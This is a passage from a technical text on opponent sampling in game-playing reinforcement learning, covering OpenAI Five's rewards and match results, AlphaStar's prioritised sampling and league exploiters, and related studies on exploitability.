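The agent learned from a more detailed reward than u, which so far has stood for winning. Winning was worth 5 points and destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6. A hero's death subtracted 1 point, and each unit of gold gained added 0.006. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% for every ten minutes of play, so destroying a barracks after half an hour was worth about 1.3 points. To keep the game zero-sum, the system subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward.

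These extra rewards made learning faster. In a small test with rewards only for winning and losing, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but it needed much more experience. However, a higher reward does not necessarily mean more wins. While tracking down a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero and found that the altered agent won about 55% of games against the original. Its total reward was about the same, and Berner and colleagues suggest that this is why training had not produced the improvement.

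The sampler, by contrast, used only wins, so the two sides of the implied game had different payoffs. A past version could be hard to beat and still give the learner plenty of reward from gold and towers. This difference in payoffs is another reason Freund and Schapire's theorem doesn't apply directly.

A setting called team spirit, τ, also changed the game during training. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

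rᵢ = (1 − τ) · ρᵢ + τ · ρ̄.

With τ = 0.3, a hero who earns a point alone keeps 0.76 and each teammate gets 0.06. With τ = 1, each of the five gets 0.2. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the run because individual rewards gave clearer feedback early on. The five heroes share one objective only at τ = 1, where the game has two players, each a team. At lower values, the game has ten players with partly conflicting interests, so a two-player equilibrium does not correctly describe what they learn.

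Training games used random hero line-ups. For matches with a draft, in which teams take turns choosing heroes, OpenAI used the network to estimate the chance of winning with each of the 4,900,896 possible line-ups. A separate program then picked the hero with the highest estimated chance of winning against the opponents' best replies. This is an explicit use of maximin, though it was only as accurate as the network's estimates.

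### Matches against professionals

The main matches against strong teams, as listed by Berner and colleagues, fall into two periods.

| Date | Opponent | Won by OpenAI Five | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | Pain Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | Chinese Legends | 0 | 1 |
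| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI (2018) reports that the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the program in the game it lost on August 5. The other games it lost that month lasted from 39 to 52 minutes. According to Berner and colleagues, the early agent relied on large fights and quick wins and had no way to recover if the other team avoided those fights.

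From October 2018, OpenAI Five won all 12 games. OpenAI attributed its improvement between August and April to eight times as much training computation, and reported that the April version beat the August one in 99.9% of games. That figure somewhat overstates the progress, because the games used the newer rules, which the August version had not trained on. The matches are also weak evidence about exploitability, because no professional team had more than four games to look for a weakness.

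### Four days against the public

OpenAI tested exploitability more directly by letting anyone play against the agent from April 18 to 21, 2019. In this event, called Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some before play started. Without those 3,140 wins, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0%.

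This is an average over teams that chose to play, so it measures expected utility against volunteers. The distribution of losses is a better clue to the worst case. Twenty-nine teams beat the agent at least once, and one of them won 10 games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three in a row. That conflicts with Berner and colleagues' totals, which leave 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at most two of those teams could have won three games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* can be read as counting the ten-win team among the three, which would resolve the difference.

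The ten wins were consecutive and followed a consistent plan, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. The players avoided team fights and attacked along separate lanes. They killed the agent's computer-controlled soldiers before the soldiers reached the players' base, which made the players' buildings much harder to destroy. They also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, and bought items suited to destroying the main building quickly once it was exposed. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found a strategy that won well over half the time. It did so within four days and without access to the network.

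Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had catalogued the agent's weaknesses but that nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits". That fits the record, since no other team came close to ten wins. But exploitability also includes strategies that take skill to carry out, and training against past versions gives little protection from strategies those versions never used.

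The sampling rule may not explain every weakness. Brockman said that the scripted parts of the system were a clear weakness that more training could not change, while the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility. OpenAI's progress measure was also unlikely to reveal such gaps, because it rated new versions against 83 reference agents, most of them from OpenAI Five's own training history.

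## AlphaStar's prioritised sampling: weighting the hardest opponents

OpenAI Five's sampler shifts slowly towards hard opponents because its scores add up results from the whole run. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, instead chooses opponents by the agent's current win rates against them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) calls this prioritised fictitious self-play.

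In StarCraft II, two players build bases and armies on a map that each can only partly see, and a player loses when all their buildings are gone. AlphaStar learned by imitating human games, then improved through reinforcement learning, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The game has many strategies that beat one another in cycles, so an agent that trains against only its latest copy risks cycling through them. Sampling uniformly from past versions avoids this, but Vinyals and colleagues object that it wastes many games on opponents the agent beats almost every time.

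Their rule draws opponent B from a set of frozen candidates with probability

f(w_B) / Σ f(w_C),

where w_B is the probability that the agent beats B, and the sum runs over all candidates C. They use two weighting functions:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p and f_var(x) = x(1 − x).

The default is f_hard, which favours the opponents that beat the agent most often and never picks one that always loses. The exponent p sets how strong the preference is. If the agent wins 90% of games against one opponent and 50% against another, the second is five times as likely to be picked when p = 1, 25 times when p = 2 and 15,625 times when p = 6. *AgilePE* (2026), on drones that chase and evade each other, samples in proportion to the failure rate (p = 1). DI-engine's *starcraft player*, an open-source version of AlphaStar's training, squares the failure rate (p = 2). *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses p = 6 for the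 bluffing card game Coup.

### The objective behind f_hard

Vinyals and colleagues suggest viewing f_hard as a smooth approximation of maximin, whereas fictitious self-play maximises an average. A short derivation shows in what sense this is true.

Take a fixed pool, and let wᵢ be the agent's win rate against opponent i. The sampler draws opponent i with probability qᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^p / Z, where Z is the sum of all the weights. The learning algorithm treats these probabilities as given and changes the policy's parameters to raise Σ qᵢwᵢ. Writing ∇ for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, the update follows

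Σ qᵢ∇wᵢ = (1/Z) · Σ (1 − wᵢ)^p ∇wᵢ = −1/((p + 1)Z) · ∇ Σ (1 − wᵢ)^(p+1).

The factor in front of the last sum affects only the size of the step. Training therefore lowers

Σ (1 − wᵢ)^(p+1),

the sum of the agent's failure rates, each raised to the power p + 1. With p = 0, this is the plain sum of failure rates, so the agent maximises its average win rate. As p grows, the largest failure rate dominates the sum, and the objective approaches maximin over the pool.

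The same calculation appears in work on federated learning, which trains one model on data held by many devices. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) aims for a model that works about equally well on every device. The method minimises a sum of the devices' errors, each raised to the power q + 1, which amounts to weighting each device's update by its error to the power q. Setting q = 0 minimises the usual average error, and a large enough q minimises the largest error on any device. In the paper's experiments, the method reduced the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average without lowering the overall average accuracy.

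The win rate in training games, which is not the objective here, can fall while the agent improves. Suppose p = 1 and the agent beats one opponent 90% of the time and another 50%. It wins 57% of its training games. If it raises the first win rate to 99% and the second stays at 50%, it meets the first opponent less often, and its training win rate drops to 51%.

How closely f_hard approximates maximin depends on the exponent p and the number of opponents. Let M be the lowest worst-case failure rate that any policy can achieve against a pool of n opponents. If we raise that policy's failure rate against each opponent to the power p + 1, the sum is at most n · M^(p+1). The policy with the lowest sum therefore can't have a failure rate above n^(1/(p+1)) · M against any opponent. AlphaStar's training created almost 900 players. For a pool of 900 and p = 2, the multiplier is about 9.7, so if M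 were 5%, the policy with the lowest sum would only be guaranteed a failure rate of at most 48% against each opponent. With p = 6, that bound would be 13%.

The exponent p affects the solution when doing better against one opponent means doing worse against another, but not when one policy can beat the whole pool every time. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, studied a similar weighting in language-model training, with questions in place of opponents. They showed that weighting updates by a function of the success rate amounts to maximising that function's integral. If a model can answer every question correctly with certainty, doing so is optimal under any such increasing objective. Likewise, if one policy could beat the whole pool every time, it would be the solution under both uniform sampling and f_hard, which would differ only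 in how quickly they reached it.

### The objective behind f_var

Sampling by f_hard can concentrate games on opponents that are far too strong, and an agent that never wins gets little indication of which actions would help. Vinyals and colleagues therefore use f_var, which favours opponents near the agent's own level, for struggling agents and for some of the opponents trained to find weaknesses.

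The same derivation, with x(1 − x) as the weight, shows that f_var raises

Σ (wᵢ²/2 − wᵢ³/3).

Improving a win rate from 45% to 55% adds about 0.025 to this sum. Improving it from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, adds less than 0.005. The objective therefore rewards gains near even odds about five times as much as equal gains against opponents the agent almost always loses to or almost always beats.

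Against strong opponents, sampling by f_var can favour the opposite of what maximin would. Suppose an agent can either win 20% of games against each of two opponents, or win 40% against one and never beat the other. Sampling by f_var favours the second option, with a score of 0.059 against 0.035, whereas f_hard with p = 1 favours the first, as maximin does.

This makes f_var hard to defend as a definition of good play, but it has a clear use as a curriculum. *No Regrets* (2024), which is about choosing training levels for agents, calls the same quantity "learnability" and notes that it is the variance of a win-or-lose outcome. It cites earlier work showing that, in two simple settings, choosing the most learnable task gives the greatest expected improvement at each step. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applies the formula to questions for language models. With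 the learning algorithms it discusses, a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing to the update. Yo and de Jong's experiments similarly showed that the tests that help most in training differ from the tests that define success.

### Ten opponents

For example, policy X might win 99% of its games against nine opponents and 10% against a tenth, while policy Y wins 80% against each of the ten. X has the better average, 90.1% against 80%, but Y has the better worst case.

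| Sampling rule | Share of X's games against its hardest opponent | Score of X | Score of Y | Better score | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (p = 0) | 10% | 0.990 | 2.000 | Lower | X |
| f_hard, p = 0.5 | 51% | 0.863 | 0.894 | Lower | X |
| f_hard, p = 1 | 91% | 0.811 | 0.400 | Lower | Y |
| f_hard, p = 2 | 99.9% | 0.729 | 0.080 | Lower | Y |
| f_var | 50% | 1.504 | 1.493 | Higher | X |

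Under f_hard, X ranks ahead of Y until p passes about 0.52, when Y moves ahead. Under f_var, X stays narrowly ahead. The rule draws X's hardest opponent in half of its games, but progress against that opponent counts for little until X wins more often.

At p = 0.5, X plays just over half its games against the opponent it usually loses to, yet the objective still ranks X above Y. A sampling rule can therefore give hard opponents a large share of training games without implementing maximin.

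Adding easy opponents can also reverse the result. Suppose the pool grows, and X wins 99% of its games against every new member while Y wins 80%. f_hard favours X again once the pool reaches 21 members with p = 1, or 92 members with p = 2. In a pool of 900, p would have to exceed about 3.5 to favour Y. Maximin would favour Y at any pool size, because the new opponents don't change either policy's worst result. With a fixed exponent, f_hard therefore moves away from maximin in this example as training adds versions that the agent can easily beat.

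These scores rank finished policies. Gradient training changes a policy in small steps, so an agent that has reached X might not reach Y, even if Y scores better.

### Conditions for the derivation

The derivation assumes that the pool is fixed, that the sampler knows the true win rates, and that all wins count equally. Under these conditions, the rule can do better than either of its predecessors at making the latest policy unexploitable. For example, suppose the pool for rock-paper-scissors has three players, one that always plays Rock, one that always plays Paper and one that always plays Scissors, and a tie counts as half a win. The agent's three win rates then always sum to 3/2, so uniform sampling favours no policy over another. With f_hard and any positive p, the sum of powers is lowest when all three win rates are equal, which happens only if the agent plays each move a third of the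 time. With small enough gradient steps, the latest policy converges to this equilibrium without averaging or regularisation.

The result depends on the three wins having equal value. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, Rock's win is worth 2 points, but a sampler based on win rates counts it the same as any other win. With p = 1 and the same pool, an agent that starts from the uniform mixture and maximises points settles at Rock 7/12, Paper 1/3, Scissors 1/12. The sampler then draws opponents in the game's equilibrium proportions (Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2, Scissors 1/4), but the agent's own policy is far from equilibrium and loses half a point per round to an opponent who always plays Paper.

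AlphaStar comes closer to the equal-value condition, since its main reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. But training doesn't maximise the win rate alone. Some games give extra rewards for following a build order or unit choice taken from human play, and a penalty discourages AlphaStar from departing from the policy that imitates humans.

The pool also changes as new copies of the agent are added. The agent initially has an even chance of beating a new copy, so f_hard gives that copy a high weight. With p = 2, the copy is 25 times as likely to be the next opponent as an older version that the agent beats 90% of the time. If the agent improves steadily, prioritised sampling therefore resembles training against recent copies. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's weight rises as soon as the estimated win rate falls.

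This quick reaction requires accurate estimates. An agent with a true win rate of 80% against some opponent has an 11% chance of winning ten games in a row. A sampler using only those ten results would estimate a win rate of 100% and give the opponent zero weight. If its estimates came only from training games, the sampler would never draw that opponent again, and the agent could forget how to beat it without anyone noticing. AlphaStar avoids this by running separate evaluation games throughout training, as does *FootsiesGym* in its fighting game.

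### Four sampling rules in StarCraft

Vinyals and colleagues compared four sampling rules in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. All games took place on one map, both players used Protoss (one of the game's three races), and training stopped after 10 billion steps. The pools contained no agents trained specifically to exploit others.

The AlphaStar team measured strength by Elo rating against a separate set of test agents. These included agents trained to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with cannons, and early agents from AlphaStar's full training run. They measured forgetting by taking the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions at each stage of training, then averaging these minimums over time.

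| Training opponents | Elo | Minimum win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, uniform sampling | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised sampling | 1273 | 70% |
| Latest copy only | 1519 | 46% |
| Half latest copy, half prioritised | 1540 | 71% |

The agent trained only against its latest copy had the second-highest Elo rating but by far the worst forgetting. On average, it won less than half its games against whichever past version beat it most often.

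The two measures rank the rules differently because they correspond to different solution concepts. Elo summarises results against many outside opponents, so it is close to a test of expected utility, and a bad result against one unusual opponent has little effect on it. The forgetting measure is a minimum, so the worst result alone determines the score. In the ten-opponent example, X would look better by a measure like Elo, and Y by one like the forgetting measure.

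Training speed probably explains much of the Elo gap, as it may have in Patwa's Big 2 runs. Ten billion steps may not be enough to make up for the games that uniform sampling wastes on easy opponents, so the experiment can't show which rule would produce the highest rating after much longer training.

Compared with uniform sampling, prioritised sampling raised Elo by 130 points but the minimum win rate by only one percentage point, although f_hard is supposed to improve the worst case. One possible reason is that these pools contained few real trade-offs. If an improving agent can beat all of its past versions at once, uniform and prioritised sampling have much the same solution, and the main benefit of prioritising is faster learning. The minimums are also hard to compare, because each agent faced its own past versions, and a 70% win rate takes more skill against a strong version than against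 a weak one.

Mixing the two kinds of opponent gave the best score on both measures, but it led latest-copy training by only 21 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 51% of games by the formula Vinyals and colleagues give. They used 11,000 games for each rating, which keeps measurement error low but doesn't account for differences between training runs. The 25-point difference in minimum win rate is the stronger argument for including past versions.

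Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole pools of agents trained with uniform and prioritised sampling, letting each side choose the best mixture of its saved agents, as in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment. They report that prioritised sampling produced the stronger pool and the less exploitable solution. They measured exploitability using only agents already in the pools, so a newly trained opponent might find larger weaknesses.

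### Results from other games

*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) trained an agent to play the card game Indian Rummy against a fixed pool of simple rule-based players. Switching from uniform to prioritised sampling raised the win rate against one opponent by 3.4 percentage points and lowered it against another by 3.7. Mohan attributes the lack of an overall benefit to the absence of cycles among these opponents. This agrees with the derivation, since without cycles a stronger policy can improve against all of them together.

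*AgilePE* found a clearer benefit in its drone pursuit task, where prioritised sampling had the best capture rate against scripted opponents, 88%. Like AlphaStar's Elo ratings, this rate is an average against outside opponents and doesn't measure the worst case.

Vinyals and colleagues describe the aim of prioritised sampling as beating everyone in the pool. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with methods that concentrate on a subset of opponents chosen by game theory. An equilibrium over the pool may give no weight to an old, generally weak version that beats the current agent, whereas prioritised sampling would bring that version back into training. But beating everyone may be impossible, as in rock-paper-scissors, and f_hard then leads to a compromise that depends on p and on which opponents are in the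 pool.

Like OpenAI Five's rule, prioritised sampling gives little protection against strategies that no agent in the pool has played. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a separate StarCraft II project, confirmed that prioritised sampling let its agent consistently surpass its past versions, but found that this was not enough to discover robust or novel policies in a game with so many cyclic strategies.

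## AlphaStar's league: adding opponents trained to find weaknesses

However a sampling rule weights an agent's past selves, it can only prepare the agent for strategies that those selves played. If P is the opponent pool, every policy π satisfies

min over b in P of u(π, b) ≥ min over all b of u(π, b),

and any gap between the two sides is a weakness that training against the pool doesn't expose. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, the earlier pool of only Rock and Paper has such a gap, because its maximin policy (Paper 3/4, Scissors 1/4) is vulnerable to Scissors.

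AlphaStar's designers trained extra agents, called exploiters, to find such opponents. In the example, an exploiter that trains only against the frozen maximin policy learns to play Scissors, which earns 3/4 of a point while Rock and Paper each lose 1/4. Once Scissors joins the pool, the maximin policy over the pool becomes Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2, Scissors 1/4, which is the equilibrium of the whole game.

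An exact best response closes the gap for the policy it responds to. When the agent's policy changes, a new gap can open, so the exploiter has to train again. The double oracle algorithm repeats these rounds with exact best responses. A neural network only approximates them, and if the exploiter earns δ less than a perfect one would, the pool can understate the agent's weakness by as much as δ. Nobody knows δ in a large game, so *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which trained best-response agents against a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, treats the agents' winnings as a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The agents' average reward fell from about 1 against an early version of the program to about 0.25 against later ones. The program probably became harder to exploit, but its remaining weaknesses may also have become harder to find.

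### How the league works

The league has three types of agent: main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. The main agents are the ones meant for use. All three types start from a network trained to imitate human players and learn with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the rules that Vinyals and colleagues set for each type.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
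|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Training opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% forgotten players and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their past versions when wins are rare | All past players |
| When a frozen copy joins the pool | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
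| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | With 25% probability after a copy |

The main agents use prioritised sampling for both the 50% and the 15% share. The 15% share repairs specific failures by covering only past main agents that the current one can no longer beat and past main exploiters that still cause it trouble. If there are none, those games go to self-play, which then makes up half the total. Vinyals and colleagues don't specify what counts as trouble. DI-engine's open-source version first checks for past exploiters that the main agent beats in less than 30% of games, then for past main agents that it beats in less than 70%.

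A main exploiter begins as an imitator of human play and faces a much stronger opponent. While its win rate is below 20%, it plays half its games against past versions of the main agents, chosen with f_var, the weighting that favours opponents near its own level. This lets it progress gradually to the current versions. Above 20%, it plays only the current main agents.

Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, so the limit of 4 billion steps gave a main exploiter about 22 hours to develop a counter-strategy, starting from a policy that imitated human play. League exploiters reached their shorter limit in about 11 hours, but they were reset only a quarter of the time, so they kept their weights for about two days on average. The resets make exploiters search for new specialised strategies instead of refining a single one.

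The league trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three races. The 12 learners ran for 44 days, each with 16,000 simultaneous games, and created almost 900 players.

### What each type of agent approximates

A main exploiter approximately maximises expected utility against the current main agents, so it is close to a best response to that narrow set of opponents. A league exploiter uses prioritised sampling over the whole pool, so it approximates maximin over the frozen players. Its 70% condition is also a worst-case test, since falling short against a single player is enough to fail it. But no other agent trains specifically to beat a league exploiter, so its success reveals little about its own weaknesses.

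The main agents combine approximate maximin with self-play. Each update raises an estimate of

0.35 · u(θ, θ̄) + 0.50 · Σ qᵢ · u(θ, θᵢ) + 0.15 · Σ rⱼ · u(θ, θⱼ),

where θ̄ stands for the current main agents, and qᵢ and rⱼ are the two sets of sampling probabilities. Past players receive up to 65% of the games, compared with 20% in OpenAI Five. That is enough to stop a cycle in weighted rock-paper-scissors. If the latest copy always plays Rock and the sampler draws only Scissors from the past, Paper averages 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 while Rock averages 0.65 × 2 = 1.30, so the agent keeps playing Rock. With OpenAI Five's shares, it would switch to Paper.

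The larger share for past players also weakens protection against opponents from outside the pool. Under the ideal conditions described for OpenAI Five, such an opponent could average at most (1 − s)/s against the agent, where s is the share of self-play and a win counts as 1. This limit is 0.25 when s = 0.8, but it rises to 1 when s = 0.5, which guarantees nothing because no opponent can average more than 1. Protection against outside strategies therefore has to come from the exploiters. If a perfect best response to the main agent could do no better than break even, the main agent would be unexploitable.

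Exploiters can be very weak overall. The one in the example always plays Scissors, so it would lose 2 points a round to Rock. DeepMind's October 2019 blog post *AlphaStar* compares exploiters to practice partners who expose a friend's flaws instead of trying to beat every possible opponent.

Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three league players in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Part of this gap arises because most players were exploiters. With one copy saved every 2 billion steps, the main agents would have contributed roughly 300 of the 900 players. That gives about 4.5 million possible trios of main agents, of which 0.004% formed cycles, and about 117 million trios with at least one exploiter, of which 2.6% did. Per possible trio, cycles were still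 several hundred times as common when exploiters were involved.

There were almost no cycles among the main agents, which is good evidence that they weren't repeating old strategies. But there could still be a counter-strategy that no league player found.

### Results with and without exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much exploiters contribute by adding one type at a time, in the same simplified setting they used to compare sampling rules.

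| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected result between two leagues when each plays its equilibrium mixture. Both measures improved at each step. By the Elo formula used earlier, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 67% of games.

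The increase in population performance is harder to interpret because the measure scores a whole league, and the larger leagues contain specialist exploiters that can join the mixture. A league could therefore improve on this measure even if its main agent stayed just as exploitable. The Elo figures describe the main agents, but the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured agents that had practised against league exploiters.

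A more direct test is to train a new best response against the finished agent. *Learning to Contest* (2026) did this with agents that try to stop a free-rider from taking more than a fair share of a common resource. Agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters had an exploitability between 1.20 and 1.51, depending on the penalty for conflict. Agents trained against one fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24, and unprotected agents scored 6. Training against learned exploiters reduced the weakness that new exploiters could find, at least in this small task.

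Results from the fighting game Street Fighter are less encouraging. *FightLadder* (2024) trained a league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen. On the left side, the league's best agent had the highest Elo, at 1682 against 1262 for PSRO and 1079 for fictitious self-play. On the right, it came just behind PSRO, with 1503 against 1517. Some of the league's Elo advantage may come from longer training, since it trained for about 700 million steps, compared with about 250 million for fictitious self-play. Newly trained exploiters still beat the league's best agents in 94% of games on each side. They beat PSRO's in 97% of games on the left and 88% on the right, and fictitious self-play's in 100% and 95%. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from these results that none of the methods came close to a Nash equilibrium.

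### When exploiters stop winning

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on, while its main agents did better against held-out opponents with hand-picked strategies. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were growing more robust.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) offer a less favourable explanation in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. In their smaller reproduction of AlphaStar's league, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to counter the main agent. A strong main agent gives an exploiter few chances to discover a winning strategy, so the exploiter can fail even when the agent still has weaknesses. *TStarBot-X* likewise concludes from the published AlphaStar results that the main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agents late in training. The league exploiters' ratings, however, kept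 rising despite the resets.

Games against people support this explanation. According to Huang and colleagues, the published replays show Grandmaster players, members of the top human league, easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack that uses defensive buildings as weapons. AlphaStar rarely sent units to scout its opponent, so it responded too late. The designers knew about the Cannon Rush and had included it in their held-out test strategies.

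The official test on Battle.net, the game's online matchmaking service, couldn't measure such weaknesses well. The final agents played 30 games with each race under anonymous accounts, against opponents chosen by the matchmaking system. They reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, all at Grandmaster level. The test measured expected utility against the players who were online. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play, where the same person could study the agent over many games and reuse whatever worked.

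Huang and colleagues tested their own agent, ROA-Star, in this way. Three professionals each played 20 games against it and were free to experiment. ROA-Star won 12 games against one of them and 10 against each of the others. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence of robustness, because nobody found a strategy that won continually. But ROA-Star had taken an early lead against all three players, so the two who finished level must have won more than half of their remaining games. The totals therefore make the agent look more robust than it was by the end.

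*VGC-Bench* (2025) reports a similar pattern in competitive Pokémon. Its best agent won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. New exploiters trained for 3 million steps won nearly 100% of games against the paper's highest-rated agents.

### The pull towards human play

Human data affected AlphaStar's results even more than the exploiters did. Before reinforcement learning, each agent learned to imitate players in the top 22% from 971,000 recorded games, and was then fine-tuned on 16,000 wins by stronger players. During reinforcement learning, two terms in the training objective kept human strategies in use.

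Training penalized agents for choosing actions with probabilities that differed from those of the imitation network. Main agents also received pseudo-rewards for following a strategy drawn from a human game, such as a build order (the first 20 buildings and units). Each kind of pseudo-reward was active a quarter of the time. The agent could also play without an assigned strategy, as it did in the evaluation.

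Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each use of human data without any exploiters, on the same Elo scale as before.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation network as the starting point | 1020 |
| With the penalty for leaving human play | 1400 |
| With human build orders and other strategy data | 1540 |

The penalty alone added 380 points, more than the two types of exploiter together. The test opponents had also started from human play, so the scale favours agents that have learned human strategies.

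These terms change the solution concept. As in magnetic mirror descent, a constant pull towards a fixed reference policy generally keeps training from settling on an exact Nash equilibrium. The penalty also applies to exploiters, so it can hide weaknesses. Suppose human players of weighted rock-paper-scissors play Scissors 1% of the time and Rock and Paper 49.5% each. An exploiter faces the earlier policy of Paper 3/4, Scissors 1/4, which loses 3/4 of a point to Scissors. If the exploiter maximises its payoff minus its Kullback-Leibler divergence from human play, with a weight of 1 on the penalty, it plays Scissors less than 3% of the time and loses 0.22 points a round, so a designer looking only at its results would not see the weakness.

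AlphaStar's penalty was presumably much weaker relative to the reward for winning, but its effect was in the same direction. The exploiters mainly searched near human play, so the league approximates a worst case over strategies that people might use. This restriction may be sensible for a program that will play against people. Learning would hardly have been possible without it, since a useful new strategy in StarCraft can require thousands of coordinated actions before it gives an advantage.

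### From a mixture of agents to one agent

The rule for choosing the final agent changed between AlphaStar's two public versions. The first version beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each in December 2018, after 14 days of league training. According to DeepMind's January 2019 blog post *AlphaStar*, the final agent was a set of players sampled without replacement from the league's Nash distribution, which is the equilibrium mixture over the players in the pool.

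Under sampling without replacement, no player appears twice in a match, which makes it harder for a human to learn from one game what to do in the next. But it does not preserve the equilibrium guarantee. Suppose a program for weighted rock-paper-scissors draws three players without replacement from the mixture Rock 1/4, Paper 1/2, Scissors 1/4. Each plays once, so an opponent who always chooses Rock is certain to gain 0 − 1 + 2 = 1 point over the three rounds. The effect would probably be much smaller in a pool of hundreds of similar players.

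The version that reached Grandmaster level used one network for each race, the main agent at the end of training, so its output rule was the latest policy. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the league's Nash distribution, which gave most of its weight to recent players. This suggests the final agents had largely overtaken their predecessors, but a mixture over the league could still have been less exploitable than any one member.

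A single network can also mix strategies, because it samples its actions from learned probabilities. AlphaStar's Zerg agent seems to have mixed little. *TStarBot-X* examined the units the agent built in its published games against human Zerg players and found the same four types throughout.

### Cheaper and more effective exploiters

AlphaStar's method depends on computing power, because exploiters must catch up with the main agent quickly after each reset. *TStarBot-X* consumed training data at about 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate and generated it at about 1/73. It first copied the league with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. Exploiter runs as long as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days each, while shorter runs produced exploiters too weak to challenge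 the main agent.

The team solved this by giving exploiters better starting points. Some began from one of six imitation networks, each trained on games with a particular unit or strategy. Others continued training from an earlier exploiter that beat the main agent in 20% to 50% of games. The full league trained for 57 days and produced 583 players. Its main agents won all 24 games against two Master players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters, although they could see more of the map at once than a human can.

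An exploiter that wins 20% to 50% of games works as a curriculum, giving the main agent opponents near its own level, as f_var does. It is not a best response to an exploitable agent. In a one-week comparison, the new exploiters improved the main agents noticeably but the league as a whole only slightly.

ROA-Star also narrows the search by adding, alongside exploiters like AlphaStar's, others that each keep to one human strategy until their next reset. Some of these start from the latest main agent and refine a strategy with which it already wins often. Others start from the imitation network and practise a strategy that the main agent rarely carries out correctly. After ten days of training on the same hardware, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents of ROA-Star and their rebuilt AlphaStar against every player in both leagues. ROA-Star's lowest win rate was 44%, compared with 1% for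 the rebuilt AlphaStar, while the averages were much closer at 84.1% and 70.2%. The exploiters account for only part of the improvement, because ROA-Star also learned to predict its opponent's strategy and received rewards for scouting.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, changed the exploiter's reward instead. A frozen target agent has its own estimate Q(s, a) of how well it will do after taking action a in situation s. At every step before the game ends, the exploiter receives

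R − αγ · max over a of Q(s′, a),

where R is the game's ordinary reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and α is a small weight. The exploiter earns more by reaching situations that the target considers bad for itself, so it gets feedback long before the result is known.

In the sword-fighting game For Honor, each of three 24-hour runs produced 11 exploiters that beat their target in at least 85% of duels. Runs that gave exploiters extra rewards for hitting or for avoiding hits produced at most nine such exploiters, and runs with ordinary exploiters did worse. The main agent from the first method beat the one from the ordinary league in 80% of 1,000 duels, but Bairamian and colleagues compared the best run of each method, so this result may not represent a typical run.

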